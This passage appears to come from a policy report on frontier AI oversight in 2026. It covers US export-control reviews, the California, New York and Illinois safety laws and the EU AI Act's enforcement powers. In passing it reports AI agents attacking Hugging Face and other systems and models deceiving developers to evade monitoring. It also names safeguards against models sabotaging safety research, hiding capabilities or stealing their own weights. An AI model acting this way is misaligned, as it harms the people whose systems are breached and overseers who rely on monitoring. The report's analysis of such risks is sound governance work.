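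The government sent no is-informed letter and cited no law, so OpenAI could legally have refused. The announcement also says the release was phased because the model was much more capable than earlier ones and tests could not remove all the uncertainty about it. OpenAI might therefore have taken some extra care without being asked. But it called the limited launch bad news, which suggests it would not have chosen one on its own.

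An open-ended threat can make such a request very hard to refuse. Suppose Alder, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections, expects to earn $20 million a day from a new model. Waiting 12 days would cost it $240 million. If it refused and the government shut the model down for 18 days, it would lose $360 million, so on revenue alone it should refuse unless it thinks the chance of a shutdown is above two-thirds. But Anthropic's letter had no end date. If Alder feared a 60-day shutdown, which would cost $1.2 billion, waiting would be cheaper if the chance of a shutdown were above 20 percent.

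### The August framework and the September accord

In August, the administration finalized the voluntary framework that OpenAI had been waiting for, but it had still not published it on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed some of what remained unclear, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether a participating company may also share its models with foreign governments.

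It makes sense to keep the benchmarks secret, because developers who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them, and attackers could learn what the government considers dangerous. These reasons don't apply to the procedure. A company needs to know how long a review takes, who decides and what it can do if it disagrees, and publishing this would not help an attacker. Secrecy also favors established companies. In September, a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework, as Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Large developers had seen a preview, but most open-source developers had not.

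On September 29, Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on what Trump calls "super intelligence." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

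The commitments became more specific on December 3, when administration officials met the signatories to discuss dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed that by December 31 it would form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety. By the same date, the companies would announce a process for internal controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways." Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

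These controls matter because they could apply to models that a company uses internally, which neither the June order's 30-day review nor a ban on release would reach. An outside auditor may also notice problems that the staff have missed or would rather not report. But the company hires the auditor, and none of the December milestones involves giving the results to the government. If an auditor finds something alarming, the company still decides what to do about the model. A company that misses a deadline might be embarrassed, but it would not have broken any law.

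### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's actions have together created a "de facto" licensing system, one that exists in practice but not in law. In its view, the export controls on Anthropic made every later request a threat, so OpenAI's cooperation was voluntary in name only. The center says the unpublished framework then made the arrangement permanent.

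The best evidence that the program is not purely voluntary comes from the administration. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could get the next company to come forward if the process was voluntary. Kessler answered that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of any company that ignores the path set out in the June order, and that companies now know this. A company that declines therefore risks losing its foreign customers, and perhaps all its customers, which leaves it little choice.

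The administration replies that it used export controls against Anthropic only after the company refused to cooperate, and that the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. An official told Axios that Trump "does not want to hurt the industry." When Trump signed the September accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Kessler told the House hearing that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security."

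The two sides are partly talking about different things. Anthropic legally needed a license to serve foreign users between June 12 and June 30. OpenAI did not need one for GPT-5.6, although the government approved its customers and decided when the model could go on general release. No law has required other companies to wait for approval since then, but they have strong reasons to treat the review process as compulsory. "De facto licensing" fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6. It is less certain that the term fits the August framework, because only the government and a few companies know what the framework requires.

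Even if this arrangement can be called licensing, it lacks most of what makes licensing useful. Under a licensing statute, missing evidence would count against the developer. Here the government must first discover the danger, or hear about it from a company like Amazon, and then decide whether to intervene. A developer that stays out of the review process and avoids attention can release its model. Export controls also do little to limit training or internal use. The June letter did restrict internal use at Anthropic by barring its foreign employees from the models, but American employees could have kept working with them.

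A licensing statute would normally also give the developer reasons for a refusal and a way to appeal. Without those, a security decision is hard to tell from a political one. This matters especially for Anthropic, because the Defense Department had labeled it a supply chain risk in February and was fighting the company in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls. The Center for American Progress concedes that the controls may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but it warns that a president could use the power to reward friends and punish critics. The administration could show that it treats companies equally by publishing the criteria it used in June and the results for comparable models.

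In its June 12 statement, Anthropic supported giving the government the power to block models under a process set by statute that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the United States has no standard way to evaluate the risks of AI models and no proportionate remedies. The June case supports this argument. If Congress had given Commerce the necessary powers, it could have ordered a temporary block on the reported technique, or a few days' pause while testers examined it. Export law instead offered a license requirement that Anthropic could not apply to some users without cutting off the rest.

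By December, Congress had not replaced the voluntary review, but Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, had proposed doing so in the American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would require developers to give the NSA a covered model before its first release and again after any substantial modification, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, with the option of another 30, to examine the model for capabilities that might enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

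A company would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. That would protect developers from indefinite delay, a protection neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could count on in June. But, as is usual with a fixed waiting period, an understaffed NSA would let models through unexamined. The waiting period should at least start only when the agency has everything it asked for.

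Like the other pending bills, this one will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised investigations of AI companies and of Commerce's chip export decisions. Those committees could subpoena the August framework and the risk assessment behind the June 12 letter.

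## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

While the federal government was inviting developers to share information voluntarily, three states began to require it. California acted first, with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, and which took effect in January 2026. He called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 are largely similar. Under all three laws, a large developer must write, publish and follow its own safety framework.

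### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by counting only the original training run.

The heavier duties and the fines apply only to large developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up that had raised $2 billion from investors but sold nothing could train a frontier model. It would have to report serious incidents, but the act sets no fine for failing to do so.

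A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using its own models internally. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain why. A company could therefore weaken a promise and release a model weeks before telling the public about the change, although a court might not accept that the unpublished version applied.

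A developer also has to publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. All frontier developers must include basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer can redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years, which an investigator could later request. However, the developer can publish the report at the same time as it releases the model, so it doesn't have to give outsiders a chance to object before the release.

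A large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its risk assessments for models in internal use, either every three months or on another "reasonable" schedule that it chooses. Kwon and Casper's complaint that the state gets no underlying data applies here, but officials still learn something from the summaries about models that no customer has seen.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign government stole the best model in the world and had not yet hurt anyone with it, the developer would not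 have to report the theft under this act. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, that can count without an injury, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and does not happen in a test designed to provoke it. A developer could use this definition to justify not reporting most of the agent break-ins of 2026.

Members of the public can also report incidents, which gives the state a source other than the developer, but the office is only required to review the developers' reports. All the reports are exempt from public records requests. From January 2027, the office will publish an annual summary with the companies' names removed. Because there are so few frontier developers, it will be hard to include much detail without identifying the companies.

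No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. The ban does not apply to reasonable statements made in good faith.

The act does not let the Office of Emergency Services inspect a developer or stop a model. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, by suing for a fine. Each year the Department of Technology must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered and recommend whether to update the definitions. The legislature would have to make any changes.

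### The stronger bill Newsom vetoed

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Newsom vetoed his more demanding bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. SB 1047 would have placed duties on auditors and companies that supply computing power, as well as on developers. It would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS considers this requirement one of the bill's most controversial parts and says none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York include it.

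Both of the dropped features would have made the state less dependent on what developers chose to write. An inspector can test whether a company is able to shut down a model, whatever the company wrote in its safety framework, and companies that rent out chips could have been a second source of information. SB 53 has no equivalent of either. Legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the bill passed, so a developer only has to disclose how much it used outside evaluators.

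Newsom has since shown more interest in ways to shut models down. By October 2026 he had signed an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue AI agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

### What New York and Illinois changed

The New York and Illinois laws copy most of the definitions and duties in California's. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* and CSIS identify the main differences.

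| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Compulsory every year from 2028 |
| Filing of ownership and business details | No | Yes | Yes |
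| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |

A developer that operates in all three states will in practice have to meet the 72-hour incident-reporting deadline. The short deadline helps officials respond while an incident is still going on, though early reports will often be incomplete. The ownership filings are a form of registration that gives New York and Illinois a current list of large developers, while California has to work out for itself which companies should have published a framework. New York can also write detailed rules under its act without new legislation.

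The Illinois audits are the biggest change, because someone other than the developer will examine the evidence. New York's bill originally required outside evaluation too, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition. Illinois does not license or supervise the auditors, so a developer may be able to choose a lenient one. An auditor who only checks whether a company follows its framework also cannot do much if the framework promises little. California addressed auditors again in September 2026 with two further measures, SB 813 and AB 1405.

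### Less than a day's revenue

The smallest company that counts as a large developer has annual revenue of a little over $500 million. California's maximum fine for a violation, $1 million, equals about 17 and a half hours of that company's revenue, or 26 minutes of revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion a year. The $3 million that New York and Illinois can demand for a repeat violation equals a little over two days' revenue for the smaller company and about 80 minutes' for the larger one.

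In the earlier example, a developer gained $50 million by breaking a rule. If the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, the state would have to prove more than 50 violations, and win the maximum for each, before the fines exceeded the gain. That assumes the developer is certain to be caught. If the chance of being caught were one in four, there would have to be more than 200 violations for the expected fines to exceed the gain.

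SB 53 does not define what counts as one violation, which affects how large the fines could get. Suppose a company releases a model without a safeguard that its framework requires and leaves it on sale for 100 days. A court might find one violation or 100. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the state laws do not clearly limit the penalty for a continuing violation to $1 million a day, so the total could be even higher. But SB 53 ties each fine to the severity of the violation, and a judge is unlikely to impose the maximum 100 times for a missing safeguard if its absence harmed nobody.

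A fine also brings bad publicity and perhaps private lawsuits. For a company that sells to banks and governments, a court's finding that it misled the public about safety could cost far more than $1 million. The risk of such losses probably deters large developers more than the fine does, but it works best on companies whose customers watch them closely.

### Rules that companies write for themselves

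The main weakness of all three laws is that each developer writes the framework that the state then holds it to. Suppose Alder, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections, promises not to release a model until three outside teams have each spent 200 hours trying to get it to help build a biological weapon. A rival, Birch, promises to "apply safeguards appropriate to the level of risk." Both then release a model after one outside team has tested it for 50 hours. Alder has broken the law, while Birch can argue that it considered 50 hours appropriate. Alder will probably make the next version of its framework vaguer to avoid the same problem.

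Some critics thought these documents were too vague even without that incentive. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found OpenAI's revised framework better organized than the old one but "underspecified." The reviewer thought the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards generally did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked.

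Defenders of SB 53 answer that publishing a framework makes a company's promises enforceable in court. A developer that ignored its own framework before 2026 risked only criticism, but now it risks a lawsuit. It cannot avoid this by having no framework or by leaving out an awkward subject such as internal use. It also cannot permanently weaken the framework in secret, because it has to publish the change and give a reason, and journalists, employees and competitors can compare the versions.

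This defense is convincing where a company promises something definite in its framework. If the company writes that a named committee reviews every release, the attorney general can ask for the minutes. The defense is much weaker for words like "appropriate" and "sufficient," because the company made the judgment and holds most of the evidence about whether it was sound. The act requires a company to describe how it "approaches" setting thresholds, which leaves it free to set them high. A legislature could fix this by writing minimum requirements into the law, such as certain tests before every release. Companies could still promise more, but they would gain less by being vague.

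### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of a self-written framework came within weeks of SB 53 taking effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model the company treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which SB 53 now obliges it to follow. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required.

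To guard against people misusing the model, OpenAI trained it to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and used automated monitors to send suspicious traffic to a less capable model, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. The Midas Project complained that the framework also required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its operators, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place.

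OpenAI replied that a High cybersecurity rating triggers those extra safeguards only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report it published with the model.

Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, found nothing ambiguous in the framework's wording. Encode had an interest in the law's success, since *Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025) lists it among the bill's sponsors. The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release. That seems right, because a clarification published with the product it excuses is hard to tell from an exception made for that product.

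The other part is factual. OpenAI based its view of the model's autonomy on indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Outsiders could not determine how autonomous the model was without access to it and to the test results, and SB 53 gave them no right to either.

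A court would have to decide how to read an ambiguous promise. Judges often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would favor the state. But they are also reluctant to punish someone for breaking an unclear rule, which would favor OpenAI. SB 53's good-faith exception protects reasonable statements about compliance, so OpenAI may have been entitled to say it had followed the framework, but the exception does not apply to the separate duty to comply with the framework.

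OpenAI could also have easily avoided the problem by amending the framework to require both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, and publishing the change with a justification. It could then have released the same model with the same safeguards and had a much stronger defense. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. A company can choose its own framework and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the framework and doesn't lie about it.

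The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation. It has apparently announced no action over GPT-5.3-Codex. The allegation therefore produced no ruling on what a framework means or how specific it must be, so other developers still have no precedent to follow.

### The attorney general's suit against OpenAI

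California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a community shares. Both claims rest on laws that apply to any business.

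These older laws can do more than SB 53, although the fine is only $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so it would take 400 violations to reach SB 53's maximum for one. Bonta is also asking the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that he wants the court to order changes too, including monitoring systems and secure testing environments. An order about testing would cover OpenAI's unreleased models. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful practices as well as deceptive ones, so a prosecutor could in principle use it to enforce SB 53, even against a developer too small to be fined under the act.

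The investigation also shows what the state can learn by asking. Bonta announced it in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month. The complaint says OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents to investigators but had disclosed only 27 publicly. Even so, the complaint accuses the company of stonewalling, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). It also says the full extent of the violations remains unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations" (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

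OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, engaged constructively with Bonta's office, and was being singled out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The court has not yet resolved the dispute.

A subpoena is powerful, but Bonta's office announced its investigation only after the attack was public knowledge. The office also needs staff who can understand the answers it receives. In February, Bonta said he was building an AI accountability program, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). The state will mostly have to rely on developers' employees to report breaches that have not made the news.

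### What whistleblowers can report

SB 53 lets certain employees report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. They can use a hotline set up under the state's general whistleblower law. An employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The attorney general can forward reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. Reports are exempt from public records requests, and from 2027 the attorney general will publish an annual summary of the reports, without names.

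A developer may not punish an employee for such a report or use a contract to prevent one. If an employee sues and shows that the report probably contributed to the retaliation, the company, which holds the personnel files, must meet the demanding standard of clear and convincing evidence to show that it would have done the same without the report. A judge can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend the order. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

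Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on what the investigation has found and done. Officers and directors see the reports at least quarterly, except for those who are accused. Employees need only a good-faith belief to use this channel, so someone with a suspicion but little evidence can start there.

The act protects only employees who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." This covers the safety team, but probably not an engineer who trains models, a salesperson who hears what a customer is doing with one, or a technician in the data center. It also leaves out contractors, including outside testers who may have seen a model's worst results. A company might argue that an employee in a borderline job was never covered, and the employee would not know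 for certain until a court decided.

Employees outside the safety team can still rely on California's general whistleblower law if they report a violation of SB 53. Whether there is a violation to report depends on how the company wrote its framework. Suppose an engineer at Alder learns that managers cut the biological weapons testing from three outside teams to one. Alder promised three, so the engineer can report a breach of the law. An engineer who sees the same thing at Birch, which promised only "appropriate" safeguards, may have no violation to report, however dangerous the model is. A member of Birch's safety team could report the danger itself, but would have to show reasonable cause to believe that it was specific and substantial and could lead to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

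## The European Union's powers over general-purpose models

The European Union also has developers write most of the evidence about their own models. Unlike the three states, it has a regulator that can demand access to a model, test it and tell the developer to take it off the market. That regulator is the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Only the office can enforce the rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The act covers any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Developers have had to follow these rules since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later.

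### What the act requires

The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk," roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold, poses this risk. The company with 10,000 chips in the earlier calculation would reach the European threshold in 29 days, compared with 289 days for the American one.

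A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so the notice can arrive before training ends. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, but it must show why. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, a power that CSIS counts among the main differences from American bills. This power could cover efficient models that the threshold misses, if someone tells the Commission about them.

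The EU AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure, according to Nemko's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*. Unlike Biden's 2023 order, the act requires companies to run tests, so failing to test such a model is itself a violation.

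Internal use is a weak point of the act too, because it regulates companies that put models on the market. A company that trains a model only for its own engineers may have no duties for that model, and the AI Office may never learn that it exists.

### The Code of Practice

The act does not specify which tests are enough or what a developer should send the AI Office. A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies much of this detail. Its safety and security chapter calls for two documents from each developer.

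One is a safety framework, much like those the three states require. It covers all of the company's most advanced models and specifies what level of risk the company considers unacceptable. The other is a model report, in which the company applies the framework to a particular model, gives the results of the risk assessment, explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and describes the safeguards.

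The AI Office should receive the model report by the time the model goes on the market. It may agree to wait up to 15 more business days if the developer is acting in good faith and sends an interim report. The office does not have to approve the report, so a developer can release a model before anyone at the office has read about it.

Under the Code, developers should also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. CSIS points out that the act itself does not require outside evaluation.

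Under the Code, the deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm, such as injury to someone's health. It must report the theft of a model's weights within five days even if the theft has not hurt anyone, whereas California requires a report only if the theft causes death or injury.

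Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the Code went beyond the act. The Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that most of the relevant developers have signed and are implementing it.

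A company that does not sign the Code has the same legal duties as one that does, and must show that it meets them in another adequate way. The Commission has warned that companies that do not sign may get more requests for information and access, because it knows less about what they do. The Commission must also consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine. The advantages of signing are modest, but signing requires little extra work from a company that already follows most of the Code.

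The European approach also makes vague promises less useful to developers. Birch, the hypothetical developer that promised only "appropriate" safeguards, could probably defend itself in California by pointing to its own wording. In Europe it would still have to show that it had assessed and reduced the risks, and the Commission could decide that 50 hours of testing by one outside team was not enough. The Commission needs its own evidence or expertise to decide that, so its investigative powers matter.

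### From a request to a recall

An investigator would normally start by asking questions and move on to the stronger powers if the answers were unsatisfactory.

| Article | What the Commission can do | What it still needs from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and other information | Complete and truthful answers |
| 92 | Test the model, or appoint experts to test it | Any access that ordinary customers cannot buy |
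| 93 | Tell the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Action to carry out the measure |
| 101 | Fine the developer | Nothing to impose the fine, but payment or assets to collect it |

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents a developer must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. A panel of independent scientists can ask the Commission to send a request. The Commission must explain the purpose, set a deadline, and warn the developer about the fines for wrong or incomplete answers. The developer remains responsible for the answers even if its lawyers supply them.

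If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a formal alert from the scientific panel. In either case, it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the Commission adopted on July 20, sets out the details of access. The Commission can ask for the source code, the weights, the servers that host the model, and tools to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. Access can extend to everything the developer's own employees have. The developer may not impose limits that seriously impede the evaluation, and the Commission can specify how fast the model must respond. These rules address one of the main weaknesses of outside testing, which is that testers can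 find few problems because the developer has given them a slow or restricted version of the model.

The Commission can also require a developer to switch off logging of what the testers do. Otherwise the developer could learn which questions the Commission asks and train its next model to do well on them. It could also see a test going badly and prepare its defense before the Commission finishes.

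Outside experts must be independent of AI companies. When choosing them, the Commission has to consider shared ownership, staff and resources, as well as any contracts with a developer in at least the previous 12 months. Unlike the auditors that Illinois developers will hire, these experts work for the regulator. But many people who know how to test frontier models have recently worked with the companies that build them, so strict independence rules could leave the Commission with few experts to choose from.

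Under Article 93, the Commission can tell a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and appointing a European representative. It can demand safeguards if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It can also tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If a developer offers to fix a problem itself, the Commission can make that offer legally binding.

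Strangely, the article does not mention a power to order compliance with Article 55, which contains the duties on testing, incidents and security. Suppose Alder, the other hypothetical developer, reveals in its answers that it protects its model weights badly. The Commission could fine Alder, but it would apparently have to evaluate the model before it could demand better security. The article's wording would let it have the model withdrawn with fewer preliminary steps, since it only has to find withdrawal "necessary and appropriate," though a court would probably expect it to try a milder measure first.

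The July regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage. It needs only preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the act. This power comes closest to the authority to suspend a model, which American agencies lack. But the Commission could not use it against a dangerous model whose developer had followed every rule, because there would be no violation on which to base the order.

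A company could also challenge the interim measures in court. The regulation is based on provisions that authorize the Commission to set procedures for evaluations and fines, and the company could argue that blocking a model is a new power rather than a procedure. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict models. This seems reasonable, but is less convincing if the Commission has skipped the steps that normally come first.

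None of these powers lets the Commission shut off a model itself. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer has to block European users. If the developer has published the weights, a recall cannot retrieve the copies people have already downloaded. Withdrawing a model from the EU market also does not stop the developer from using it internally in California.

### What refusal and false answers cost

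The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It applies to a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, ignores a request for information, gives incorrect or misleading answers, denies access to a model, or fails to carry out a measure. Three percent of turnover is about 11 days' revenue, whereas a $1 million Californian fine is 26 minutes' revenue for a company with annual revenue of $20 billion.

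For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. If the developer expected the full fine, a chance of detection above about 8 percent would be enough to deter it from breaking a rule to gain €50 million. The deterrent looks weaker for small developers. The maximum is €15 million for those with a turnover below €500 million, so one that gained €50 million would still profit even if it were certain to be caught.

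The act is less successful at making companies tell the truth, because the maximum fine for lying is the same as for the violation the lie conceals. Suppose the developer with €20 billion in turnover expects a €600 million fine if it answers a request honestly. If it lies and the Commission finds out, it might receive two fines, totaling €1.2 billion. Lying would be cheaper on average if the chance of discovery was below 50 percent. If the Commission imposed only one fine for both offenses, lying would be cheaper on average at any chance of discovery below 100 percent.

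This overstates the temptation to mislead the Commission, because the Commission might reduce the fine for a candid company, and a public finding of dishonesty would hurt sales. But Article 101 does not guarantee a lower fine for candor and, unlike the American law on false statements, does not provide for prison sentences.

A company might also refuse access to a model because it expects the tests to go badly. If the model earned €2 billion a year in Europe, paying a €600 million fine could be better than losing that revenue. The Commission would then have to restrict the model to make refusal unprofitable. Periodic penalty payments could have made a long refusal increasingly expensive, but Article 101 mentions them without setting a rate. The Commission can take the length of the violation into account only when it sets the fine.

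Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission generally has five years from the end of a violation to impose a fine. Each step in its investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court.

### Evidence that does not come from the developer

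The Commission can test a released model without the developer's help by using it as any other customer would. Such tests can reveal weak safeguards, but not what an unrestricted version of the model can do or how well the developer protects the weights. To find that out, the Commission needs help from the developer or someone who works with the developer.

The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports and supporting documents from people with a professional connection to a developer. That should include the contractors and engineers whom California's SB 53 does not protect. The Commission can ask follow-up questions without learning the person's identity. Anonymity offers limited protection, however, when only a few people have seen a document.

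Companies that build products on somebody else's model can also file complaints, as *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains. A well-supported complaint can give the AI Office the facts it needs to open an inquiry, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. These companies may notice faults that the developer missed or ignored, but they depend on the developer for access to the model.

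The AI Office can make surprise visits in some cases, under a different part of the act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a* sets out powers to enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with help from the police if necessary. These powers do not extend to premises elsewhere, such as a data center in Texas. They apply to certain AI systems, meaning products such as chatbots, rather than to the models underneath. But the office also supervises systems that a developer builds on its own model, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains, so an inspection of a chatbot could turn up evidence about its model.

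### The first months of enforcement

Since 2025 the AI Office has mainly worked through "technical compliance dialogues," in which developers explain how they assess and reduce risks. The Commission calls these its "first tool of choice" and planned to intensify them after August 2026, using its formal powers only where the dialogues were not enough.

The AI Office used those powers within weeks, sending its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

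Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. Separate requests about copyright went to more than 30 companies.

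The Commission did not initially name the recipients of its information requests. Its spokesman said on September 1 that it was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent security incidents, according to Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*. A later cash.ch headline, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, named both companies as recipients. Virkkunen suggested that some of the industry's warnings about its own products might be marketing, but said a company that considers its system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

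The letters were titled "Simple request for information," so it is not entirely clear what happens to a company that ignores one. Under Article 75a, which applies to AI systems, nobody has to answer a simple request, but any answer must be correct. Article 91, which applies to models, makes no such exception and says the developer "shall supply" the information. However, Euractiv reports that the Commission would send a second request before fining a company that did not reply, so a company could probably gain some time by ignoring the first.

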